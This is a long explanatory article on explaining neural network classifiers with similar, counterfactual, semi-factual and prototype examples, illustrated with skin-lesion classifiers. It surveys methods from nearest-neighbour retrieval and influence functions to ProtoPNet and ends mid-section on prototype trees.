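# Explaining neural network decisions with similar and dissimilar examples

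## What it means to explain a decision by example

Example-based methods explain a machine-learning model's decision about one input by showing other inputs. Some show cases that the model treats the same way as the original, while others show cases that closely resemble the original but that the model treats differently. These methods are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. They are an alternative to saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. People have long used examples to explain their own decisions. Lawyers in common-law countries cite precedents with the same outcome and also precedents with similar facts but a different outcome, a parallel that *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) draws.

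Scanoma, a smartphone app, estimates from a picture of a skin lesion how likely the lesion is to be malignant. If the score is high, one way to explain it to the user is to show a different lesion that also scores high. Another is to show the same lesion, slightly altered so that its score falls below the threshold for malignancy. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, produced altered pictures for Scanoma and four other skin-cancer classifiers. In the pair they use as an illustration, the benign version has lighter and more even pigment, and the skin around the lesion has fewer brown spots. From this pair, they infer that the classifier relies on dark pigment and brown spots to call the lesion malignant. A dermatologist would also look at the pigment. The spots may hint at a patient's age or sun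 exposure, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them.

### Classifiers, boundaries and latent spaces

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a class *f(x)*. For a picture, *x* is a list of numbers. The skin-lesion network that Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) built in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. It returns one of eight diagnoses. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. The original lesion and its altered, benign version lie on opposite sides of this boundary.

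Calling two inputs close requires a distance *d(x, x′)*, and the choice of distance affects which examples count as similar. Comparing two images pixel by pixel mostly describes the data, and it is sensitive to irrelevant changes. If the photographer moves the camera slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes even though the lesion is the same. A neural network turns the image, layer by layer, into other, usually shorter, lists of numbers, and the space of these internal vectors is called a latent space. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) credits Caruana and colleagues with the proposal to measure similarity there, by running both inputs through the trained network, taking the vectors from the last hidden layer, and computing the straight-line distance between them. This distance depends on the model as well as the data, because two pictures count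 as similar if the network has encoded them similarly.

A generator is a second model that produces new inputs. An autoencoder, for instance, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder that turns such a vector back into an image. A small change to the vector therefore changes the image. Metta and colleagues' autoencoder describes each lesion with 256 numbers, which form the generator's own latent space, separate from the classifier's. They trained the two networks separately, partly to show that the explanations could work even without the classifier's original training data. "Close in latent space" can therefore refer to the generator's space or the classifier's, and only the classifier's space involves the model whose decision needs explaining.

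### Why this class rather than that one?

Showing a case that came out differently answers what philosophers call a contrastive question, about why one thing happened rather than another. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to build up food reserves explains why India had one rather than some other country. Both causes were at work, and which one explains the famine depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind, which Lipton calls the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, and the psychologist Hilton (1991) argued that one cannot understand a causal question without working out the contrast it presupposes.

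Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to the attention of computer scientists. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and the first of his four main findings is that people ask why one event happened instead of another. He illustrates this with an imaginary arthropod classifier, whose decisions can be explained this way without a full account of what makes a beetle. In his simplified table of features, an animal is a beetle rather than a spider because it has six legs instead of eight, and a beetle rather than a fly because it has two eyes instead of five.

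The foil can change the explanation of a real network's decision too. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed heat maps for a picture of a spoonbill. An ordinary map, for the question "why spoonbill?", highlighted the bird's body. With a flamingo as the foil, the map highlighted the neck. For a picture of a bull mastiff, the map highlighted the dog's face with most of the 999 other classes as the foil, including golf balls and minibuses. It highlighted something more specific, the snout, only when the foil was a visually similar class such as the boxer. The choice of foil therefore seems to matter most among classes that the network could plausibly have confused.

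When there are just two classes, benign and malignant, the foil can only be the class that the classifier did not choose, but with eight diagnoses the explanation method has to pick one. In an example from Metta and colleagues, an autoencoder generated variants of a picture of a benign mole. The classifier labelled 41% of them as a mole, 26% as a benign keratosis, 18% as a basal cell carcinoma, and the rest as two other diagnoses. Benign keratosis was the most common alternative, but the rule that their method extracted for leaving the "mole" class led to basal cell carcinoma. A doctor hesitating between a mole and a benign keratosis would therefore get an explanation about a different diagnosis.

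A contrast with another outcome also requires saying what would have had to be different. The usual starting point is David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), which analyses statements of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Roughly, such a statement is true if C holds in the possible worlds where A is the case and that otherwise resemble ours as much as possible. To judge whether kangaroos without tails would topple over, one imagines away the tails and changes as little else as possible. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied the idea to automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. The paper defines the ideal explanation as one that alters the input as little as possible, and so describes the closest possible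 world in which the algorithm returns the other answer. In the notation above, the altered input is the *x′* with the smallest *d(x, x′)* among all inputs for which *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*.

Wachter and colleagues stress that such a statement describes what the decision-maker believes, which may be false. If someone trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, "you would not have trusted her had she been a Leo" correctly explains that trust, even though the belief behind it is silly. Likewise, the altered picture of the skin lesion shows that the brown spots matter to the classifier, but it is no evidence that they have anything to do with cancer.

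Some experimental evidence supports the view that people reason by imagining such alternatives. Miller describes a study by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants watched two balls collide near a gate and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that participants followed the path one ball would have taken.

### Kinds of example

A similar example is an input that resembles the query (the case being explained) and that the classifier puts in the same class. It can raise confidence in a decision or help explain a mistake, but the viewer has to guess which of the shared features counted. Poché and colleagues point out that if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour mattered when the model relied on the shape.

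A counterfactual is an input close to the query that the classifier puts in a different class. Comparing the two narrows down what could have led to the classifier's decision, since only their differences can account for the different answers. The definition doesn't require people to be able to see or understand those differences, so it also includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that people barely notice or find meaningless.

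A semi-factual is an example in which a feature changes a lot but the decision stays the same. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, describe a bank customer with a credit score of 550 who asks for $20,000 and gets it. The bank would also have approved $65,000, but not $70,000. From this he can see that the amount mattered less than he thought, and he can ask what did matter, which in this case is his credit score. Aryal and Keane looked for that pattern in about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals produced by eight existing methods. In 89% of them, the altered feature contributed less to the decision as it changed, while some other feature contributed more. These data were all in tables, with a column for each feature. The equivalent experiment is much harder on images, because a photograph has no column for pigment that one could increase until the diagnosis changes.

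A prototype is a stored case, or part of one, that represents a class. Similar examples, counterfactuals and semi-factuals are defined relative to the query, whereas a prototype of a benign mole can be the same picture for every patient.

Methods also differ in where they get their examples. Some select them from existing data, usually the training set. Others have the network learn them during training, as with prototypes, or use a generator to make new ones. Poché and colleagues favour selection because a real case is plausible by definition and no second model is needed to explain the first. The drawback is that where the data are sparse, the nearest real case may be far from the query and differ from it in many ways.

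Lipton described the same trade-off well before image generators existed. He compares contrastive explanation to a controlled experiment. If Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not, then Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones had no syphilis. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that world, so we look for a doppelgänger, a real person who we hope differs from Smith in little else. A selected counterfactual is such a doppelgänger, while a generated one attempts the ideal comparison and is useful only to the extent that the generator can hold everything else fixed. Users appear to feel some of this tension, since participants in *Comparables XAI* (2026) were willing to consider a closer hypothetical case over a more distant real one but trusted it somewhat less.

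### Three questions about faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does and why. It is tempting to treat it as a single quantity. For examples it helps to ask three separate things:

- Validity: does the classifier really give the example the class claimed for it?
- Generality: does the difference on display represent what generally moves the classifier?
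- Mechanism: is the comparison with the example part of the computation that produced the decision?

A counterfactual example can be valid without showing a classifier's general rule or how it reached its decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives a toy classifier that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. On a freezing day, it therefore picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. A counterfactual explanation might say that it would have picked the mountains if she had liked skiing. Running the classifier again with that change confirms this, so the example is valid. But on a mild day the same change still leads to the cinema, and on a hot day she goes to the beach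 either way. It would be wrong at two of the three temperatures to conclude that the classifier sends skiers to the mountains. The classifier also made its original decision by checking the temperature and her favourite activity against a few conditions, not by comparing her with a skier.

The counterfactual is true of one friend on one day, but it can mislead a reader who generalises from it. That mistake is easy to make because, according to Amgoud and Cooper's analysis, nearly all existing counterfactual methods give local reasons, which apply to a single input rather than to a class.

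Validity is the easiest of the three to check, because it only takes another run of the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues discarded altered pictures that the classifier placed on the wrong side of the threshold. Methods that retrieve similar examples do not always make this check, according to Poché and colleagues, and may then support a decision with an example that the classifier would have decided differently.

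Showing that an explanation applies generally takes far more work. In the opening case, the pigment and the brown spots changed together, so a single pair of pictures cannot show whether either change would have been enough alone. DeGrave and colleagues trained their generator to change only attributes that push the classifier's score in the intended direction. Two dermatologists, who did not know which picture was which, then recorded the differences they saw across thousands of images. Some of these differences were medically sensible, and some, such as hair or a pink tint on the surrounding skin, were doubtful. The researchers could test the tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images and changing nothing else. Making the images pinker led one classifier, DeepDerm, to make more benign predictions and another, Scanoma, to make more malignant ones, as the generated pictures had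 suggested. This is strong evidence that colour balance acts as a shortcut, a feature that helps to predict the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. Most of the other attributes cannot be tested this way, because current tools cannot add or remove, say, an irregular pigment network without disturbing the rest of the picture. For those attributes, the evidence is how often the dermatologists noticed the difference.

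By design, none of the skin-lesion explanations above describes how the classifier reached its decision. They are post hoc, which means that a separate method produces them after the classifier has been trained. The classifier had already scored the lesion before the altered picture existed. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a counterfactual can show a layperson how a decision depends on external facts without explaining the millions of interacting variables inside the model. However, a reassuring look-alike chosen after the decision can easily be what Miller calls a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

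The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) cites Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument for replacing opaque models with inherently interpretable ones, based on a right to explanation and the effects opaque models can have on society. For explanation by example, this means using a network that reaches its decision by comparing the input with stored prototypes, so that the comparison is part of the computation. The user may still misread the comparison, for example by thinking the network matched two objects because both are red when it matched them because both are round.

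## Selecting examples from existing data

The simplest source of examples is the classifier's training data. The main choice is which of its several thousand cases to show, and different ranking rules often select different ones.

### Nearest neighbours

The search first runs every training image *xᵢ* through the classifier and stores the vector *h(xᵢ)* from the last hidden layer along with the predicted class *f(xᵢ)*. For a query *x*, it then computes the distance from *h(x)* to every stored vector. The similar example is the closest training image with *f(xᵢ) = f(x)*, and the counterfactual is the closest one with *f(xᵢ) ≠ f(x)*, called the nearest unlike neighbour. Using predicted classes rather than dataset labels guarantees that both examples are valid, even if the classifier got some training images wrong.

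The result depends on the layer and the distance measure. Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each skin lesion, the darkness of the pigment and the redness of the surrounding skin. Its hidden layer keeps the first number and divides the second by four. It answers "malignant" if the first hidden number is above 3. The query has darkness 4 and redness 4, so its hidden vector is (4, 1) and the answer is "malignant". The training set contains three lesions:

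| Lesion | Input | Hidden vector | Predicted class | Distance between inputs | Distance between hidden vectors | Cosine similarity of hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 4) | (2, 1) | benign | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.976 |
| B | (4, 8) | (4, 2) | malignant | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.976 |
| C | (8, 8) | (8, 2) | malignant | 5.66 | 4.12 | 1.000 |

If examples can come from any class, A is the closest to the query by input distance, so a benign lesion is used to support a malignant verdict. B is the closest in the hidden layer, where redness matters less. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, so C, whose vector is exactly twice the query's, is the most similar. A and B have equal cosine similarity to the query, even though the classifier assigns them to different classes.

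In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 similarity measures on images, text and tables. They first used each measure to rank the training cases twice, once with a trained network and once with a randomly weighted one. If the two rankings agree, the measure depends little on what the network learned. Distance in the last hidden layer passed this test, but distance across all hidden layers failed, with correlations between the two rankings above 0.7 on some datasets.

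They then checked whether the top-ranked case belonged to the class predicted for the query. It did 62% of the time when cases were ranked by distance between inputs, and 88% of the time when they were ranked by distance in the last layer. For a harder test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained networks on those, and checked whether the top-ranked case came from the query's original class, for example whether a picture of a cat retrieved another cat. The last layer did no better than the raw inputs on this test (63% for the last layer, 64% for the inputs). Using the last layer therefore helped to find cases of the right class, but not cases within that class that were more like the query.

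The best measure was the cosine similarity between gradients, which scored 99.6% on the class test and 75% on the harder one. A case's gradient describes how the error on that case changes with each of the network's weights, so two cases count as similar if training on them would push the weights in the same direction. The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because filtering cases by class would do as well. Computing a gradient requires the case's label, and Hanawa and colleagues show that in a simple linear classifier this favours cases with the same label. The 75% is better evidence, since the label-dependent part of the measure, used alone, did no better than chance on the harder test.

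### Twin systems

Plain distance in the last layer gives every hidden number the same importance, whether or not it affected the decision. Twin systems try to correct this. They pair a neural network with a case-based reasoning system, an older kind of AI that handles a new problem by retrieving similar solved ones. The network makes the prediction, and the case-based system searches the same training data for cases to explain it. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reports 21 earlier systems of this kind, some from the 1990s.

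The version that Kenny and Keane (2019) tested in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* compares cases by their contributions to the prediction. If *xᵢ* is now the *i*-th hidden number of a case and *wᵢ* is the weight connecting it to the predicted class, its contribution is *cᵢ = xᵢwᵢ*. The twin retrieves the case whose list of contributions is closest to the query's. In the example above, suppose the weights are 1 and 0 for "malignant" and −1 and 0 for "benign". The query and B then both have the contributions (4, 0), while C has (8, 0) and A has (−2, 0), so the twin retrieves B. Redness doesn't affect this search because it played no part in the decision. When further layers lie between the chosen layer and the output, there is no single weight to multiply by, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with DeepLIFT, a method for making saliency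 maps.

The twins were evaluated by how often the nearest stored cases gave the same class as the network. In five tests on image datasets, average agreement rose from 0.849 with plain activations to 0.996 with contributions. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where agreement between a large pre-trained network and its twin rose from 0.705 to 0.984.

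Two features of the experiment raise these numbers. Kenny and Keane first removed the training cases that the network misclassified. Agreement was lower with those cases left in, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The method also computes contributions for the class the network predicted, so the search uses some information about the prediction it is tested on reproducing. High agreement shows that the twin reproduces the network's outputs well, but not that the retrieved case reflects the reasons for the network's prediction. Kenny and Keane place the approach closer to justification than to transparency. Poché and colleagues add that it inherits any faults of the saliency method, and that other researchers have questioned whether such methods capture a network's internal process.

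The retrieved cases can still help explain mistakes. One network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest neighbours were all labelled 0 but looked like 6s, which makes the error understandable and points to the training data. For a correctly classified 4, the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9, and a heat map highlighted the gap at the top of the 4 that a 9 would close.

### Prototypes and criticisms

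A different use of stored cases is to summarise a whole dataset or class. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, select two sets of real cases: prototypes, which are typical, and criticisms, which the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, relies on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. For *n* data points *x* and *m* prototypes *z*, its square is

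MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢⱼ *k(xᵢ, xⱼ)* − (2/(*nm*)) Σᵢⱼ *k(xᵢ, zⱼ)* + (1/*m*²) Σᵢⱼ *k(zᵢ, zⱼ)*

The kernel *k* is a similarity score, typically exp(−γ‖*x − x′*‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity among the data and does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The second term favours prototypes close to the data, and the third penalises prototypes close to one another. In slides presenting the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) calls these two effects relevancy and redundancy.

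For example, a dataset might contain nine photographs of dogs on grass and one of a dog in a costume, with *k* equal to 1 within each group and 0 between them. With one grass photograph as the only prototype, MMD² is 0.82 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.02. With the costume photograph, it is 0.82 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.62, so the grass photograph is the better prototype. To choose several prototypes, the algorithm starts with none and repeatedly adds the point that lowers MMD² the most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

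The criticisms come from the witness function,

*w(x)* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *k(x, xᵢ)* − (1/*m*) Σⱼ *k(x, zⱼ)*

which is positive where the data are denser than the prototypes and negative where the prototypes are denser than the data. MMD-critic selects points where its absolute value is large, with an extra term that favours variety. On photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A pilot study with four participants gave some support to showing criticisms along with prototypes. More recently, *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which images people should label, suggested that atypical cases might also help annotators to label accurately, but left that untested.

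None of these formulas contains the classifier *f*. MMD-critic describes the data using whatever representation the kernel is computed from, which in the dog experiment was a network's 2,048-number description of each photograph. It can therefore show that a training set has few dogs in costumes, but not that a classifier gets them wrong. According to Poché and colleagues, the classifier can be taken into account by running it on the selected cases and looking for errors, or by selecting the cases in its latent space. Kim and colleagues proposed kernels that depend on the model, such as the Fisher kernel, as future work. The Fisher kernel later came last in Hanawa and colleagues' class test, at 23%, although that test involved finding a similar example for one query, not summarising a dataset.

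### Influence functions

An input's similarity to a training case does not show that the case affected the classifier. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for the training cases whose removal would change a prediction the most. Retraining the network without each case in turn would measure this directly, but it is far too slow for a large training set, so they adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

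Training chooses the parameters *θ̂* that minimise the average loss, (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L(zᵢ, θ)*, where *L* measures the error on one labelled case *zᵢ*. Now give one case *z* a little extra weight *ε*. The best parameters shift at the rate −*H*⁻¹∇*L(z, θ̂)*. Here ∇*L* is the gradient of that case's loss, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which captures how strongly the training data as a whole resist the shift. Following the shift through to the loss on the query gives the influence:

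*I(z, z_query)* = −∇*L(z_query, θ̂)*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L(z, θ̂)*

Deleting a case amounts to setting *ε* to −1/*n*, so the query's loss changes by roughly −*I*/*n*. If the loss goes up, the case was helpful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a convention in which removing a case with a positive score should make the model less confident in its prediction.

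The formula compares how two cases affect the parameters, and these effects can be related even if the pictures are not. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of a large image network to tell dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were dogs that looked nothing like the fish. A correctly labelled case can also do harm. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, one unusual 7 made it less likely to recognise another 7.

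Their hospital example shows what this can add to a search for similar examples. From a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, so that three of the four remaining children had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on these data made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential training examples.

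Koh and Liang tested the accuracy of influence estimates on a small network for handwritten digits, with only 2,616 parameters. They retrained it without each of the 100 most influential cases in turn and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. Poché and colleagues report that Basu and colleagues later found the estimates fragile in deep networks because the mathematical assumptions do not hold there. Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates approximate a different quantity from the effect of retraining, but remain useful for explanation. If they are right, an influence score does not quite measure what would have happened if the network had been trained without that case.

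Influence functions are also a poor way to find similar examples. In Hanawa and colleagues' class test, the top case had the right class only 37% of the time. The score multiplies the lengths of the gradients as well as comparing their directions, and outliers with a high loss have very long gradients. Ignoring *H*, if the query's gradient is (1, 0), a case with the same gradient scores 1, while an outlier with the gradient (20, 60) scores 20 even though it points mostly in another direction. Hanawa and colleagues found the same few extreme images coming up for many different queries. Normalising the lengths raised the 37% to 78%. A user who expects a look-alike will often be baffled by the original method's choices, but the test doesn't show that it finds the wrong influences.

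### Memory Wrap

In all the methods described so far, the classifier makes its decision without using the example. *Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) changes the classifier so that it uses stored cases in its prediction. Unlike networks with learned prototypes, it uses randomly chosen training images, 100 at a time in the main experiments.

Memory Wrap replaces the last layer of an existing image classifier. The rest of the network encodes the query and the 100 stored images as vectors. The sparsemax function converts the cosine similarities between the query and the stored images into weights. The weights add up to 1, and most are exactly zero. The weighted sum of the stored images' vectors forms a memory vector, which a small final network uses with the query's vector to predict the class. The similar example is the stored image with the largest weight among those predicted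 to be in the query's class, and the counterfactual is the one with the largest weight among the others. Sometimes there is no counterfactual because no image of another class has a positive weight.

The change improved accuracy when training data were scarce. With 1,000 training images of house numbers, MobileNet-v2's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 66.9%, but with 5,000 the gain was only about three percentage points. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the same network improved from 38.6% to 43.9%. With the full datasets, the modified networks mostly performed similarly to the standard ones. La Rosa and colleagues did not tune the training settings for either version, so some of the largest gaps may reflect weak baselines.

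One check of the examples was to classify the stored image with the largest weight as a new query, using a fresh set of stored images. For MobileNet-v2, it received the same class as the original query in 74% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of training data. This mostly tests validity, and a good nearest-neighbour search might pass it too. It does not measure how much the prediction would change if that image were missing from the memory.

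When the stored image with the largest weight belonged to a different class from the prediction, the network trained on 5,000 house numbers was right only 49% of the time, compared with 89% overall. An application could use this mismatch as a warning. For one query, the stored images with the largest weights shared its colours but not its shape, which suggested that the network was relying on the background.

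The examples may not fully account for the decision, because the final network also receives the query directly, and its output could depend mainly on that. La Rosa and colleagues trained a variant in which the query affects the answer only by setting the weights on the stored images. It performed about as well in many settings, including 75.6% against 75.3% with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but worse in others, such as 60.6% against 66.9% with 1,000 house numbers. The variant seems better for explanation when it performs almost as well. Even then, the encoder that measures similarity is opaque, and a different random draw of 100 images can produce a different explanation for the same query.

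### Limits of real cases

Where data are sparse, the nearest case may be far from the query. This is especially a problem for counterfactuals, which should lie just across the decision boundary. Poché and colleagues mention one method, Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR, that shows users a nearest unlike neighbour and a semi-factual between it and the query. The two examples are meant to bracket the boundary, but a line between distant cases may cross it several times.

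For data in tables, *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a partial remedy for the many differences between real cases. The method finds pairs of stored cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features, takes the pair nearest to the query, and copies those one or two differences onto the query. For signals such as heartbeats, a related method starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and uses it to alter only the stretch that most affects the classifier's decision. Both methods use real data as a guide, but they generate a new case instead of selecting an existing one.

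Finally, the training data may be unavailable or private. A hospital that shares a trained classifier may be unable to share its patients' photographs, and an app that explained a diagnosis with a similar real photograph would show one patient's lesion to another. This problem is harder to avoid with Memory Wrap, which needs stored images even to make a prediction.

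## Networks that classify by comparison with learned prototypes

A prototype network learns the prototypes it compares queries with, whereas Memory Wrap compares each query with training images drawn at random. The prototypes start as arbitrary vectors in latent space, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. MMD-critic, by contrast, picks its prototypes from existing data without training anything. Once trained, a prototype network compares every query with the same prototypes and computes its answer from those comparisons. Cynthia Rudin, an advocate of interpretable models, co-wrote the two papers on which most later designs build.

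### Prototypes drawn by a decoder

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) adds a prototype layer to an autoencoder. This layer computes the squared distance from the encoded image *e(x)* to each of *m* prototypes *pⱼ*. A final layer multiplies the distances by learned weights and adds them up to give a score for each class. The version for handwritten digits compresses 784 pixels into 40 numbers and uses 15 prototypes. The prototypes are in the same space as the encoded images, so the decoder can turn them into pictures too.

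A prototype that helps with classification could still decode to a meaningless blur. The training loss therefore has four terms:

*L* = *E* + *λR* + *λ*₁*R*₁ + *λ*₂*R*₂

*E* is the usual classification error. *R* is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between each training image and its decoded version, and keeping it low makes the decoder's pictures trustworthy. The other two terms tie the prototypes to the data:

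*R*₁ = (1/*m*) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖*pⱼ* − *e(xᵢ)*‖²

*R*₂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*e(xᵢ)* − *pⱼ*‖²

*R*₁ is low when every prototype is close to some training image, and *R*₂ is low when every training image is close to some prototype. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number and three training images have the values 0, 1 and 10. Prototypes at 0 and 1 give an *R*₁ of 0, but *R*₂ is 27 because no prototype is close to the third image. Prototypes at 0.5 and 10 reduce *R*₂ to 0.17. Adding a third prototype at 100 would leave *R*₂ unchanged but raise *R*₁ to 2,700.

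Li and colleagues tested the two terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, which the network had to sort by viewing angle. Without *R*₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Without *R*₂, some prototypes were near-duplicates, and the set as a whole did not cover all the data.

A user who sees only a prototype's picture can misunderstand its role in the classification. Because the layer computes distances, a class normally has strongly negative weights on its own prototypes, so an image far from them gets a lower score for that class. The three prototypes that looked like a 6 all had weights of about −11 for the class 6. But one prototype that looked like a 2 had a weight of only −2.7 for the class 2, weaker than its weights for 7 (−4.8) and 8 (−4.1). Li and colleagues point out that it resembles a 7 if one hides its tail.

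A fixed set of prototypes also doesn't show how uncertain the explanation is. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) replaces each prototype with a probability distribution. The network classifies a query several times, with different prototypes drawn from these distributions. If the query is far from all the prototypes, none of them is a good example for explaining the decision, and the user can be warned. If it is about equally close to the prototypes of two classes, the explanation is ambiguous.

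### ProtoPNet

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) dropped the decoder because it failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. They also made each prototype represent part of an image instead of the whole, since two photographs of the same bird species may differ in pose and background but have similar heads.

ProtoPNet, a network by Chen and colleagues, starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 patch vectors *z* corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. A prototype *p* is a vector of the same length. For CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in total.

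The network computes the squared distance *d*² = ‖*z − p*‖² between each patch vector and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity:

*s* = log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*))

The small constant *ε* keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 positions, which measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the picture. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class. Initially, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

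For an illustration, let *ε* be 0.0001, and suppose that class A has two prototypes and class B has one. The best-matching patches of a query are at squared distances of 0.1 and 1 from the prototypes of A and 4 from the prototype of B. The similarities are then about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.22, and the scores are:

A: 2.40 + 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.22 ≈ 2.98

B: 0.22 − 0.5 × (2.40 + 0.69) ≈ −1.32

The network predicts A with a probability of about 99%. Most of A's score comes from the first prototype, because the logarithm gives very close matches high scores. A perfect match would contribute 9.21.

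An explanation shows the user which parts of a photograph matched which stored parts, and how many points each match added. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototypical head of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a prototypical wing.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its prototypes and its patch vectors together, while the weights of the final layer stay fixed. The loss adds two terms to the classification error:

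Clst = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min ‖*z − p*‖², over the patches of image *i* and the prototypes of its own class

Sep = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ min ‖*z − p*‖², over the patches of image *i* and the prototypes of all other classes

If the query in the example were a training image of class A, it would contribute 0.1 to the clustering term and −4 to the separation term. Lowering the clustering term pulls one of the image's patches towards a prototype of A, while lowering the separation term pushes all its patches away from the prototype of B. A feature that both classes share, such as a brown wing, therefore makes a poor prototype for either. The fixed weights of −0.5 have a similar effect, because they lower the correct class's score when an image matches another class's prototype.

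In the second stage, projection, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. Each prototype is then exactly the network's encoding of part of a known photograph, so an explanation can show that photograph instead of using a decoder to generate a picture of the prototype.

Projection moves each prototype onto its nearest patch, so the network compares queries with the same patch it displays. Without projection, the network could display the same patch, but it would still compare queries with the original prototype vector. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that the nearest patch could be arbitrarily far from that vector.

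Moving the prototypes can change the scores. If projection increased the first squared distance in the example from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity would fall from 2.40 to 1.79 and the scores would become 2.37 and −1.02, so the network would still choose A. Chen and colleagues prove that small enough moves cannot change a correct prediction if the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, however, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9 points, more than a perfect match with one prototype could add in the example. Measuring accuracy before and after projection is more informative for most purposes.

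In the third stage, only the final layer changes. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is B because it does not look like A". If these weights reached zero in the original example, the scores would be 3.09 for A and 0.22 for B.

To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the source photograph and draw a rectangle around the highest 5% of values. The location is only approximate, since a patch vector in a deep network can also depend on pixels outside the rectangle. Displaying real patches also raises the same privacy problem as displaying selected examples.

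### Fewer comparisons per decision

Few users would read through the 2,000 similarities behind a ProtoPNet decision. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a binary decision tree, called ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype. If the closest patch of the query is at distance *d* from that prototype, a share exp(−*d*) of the query goes right and the rest goes left.

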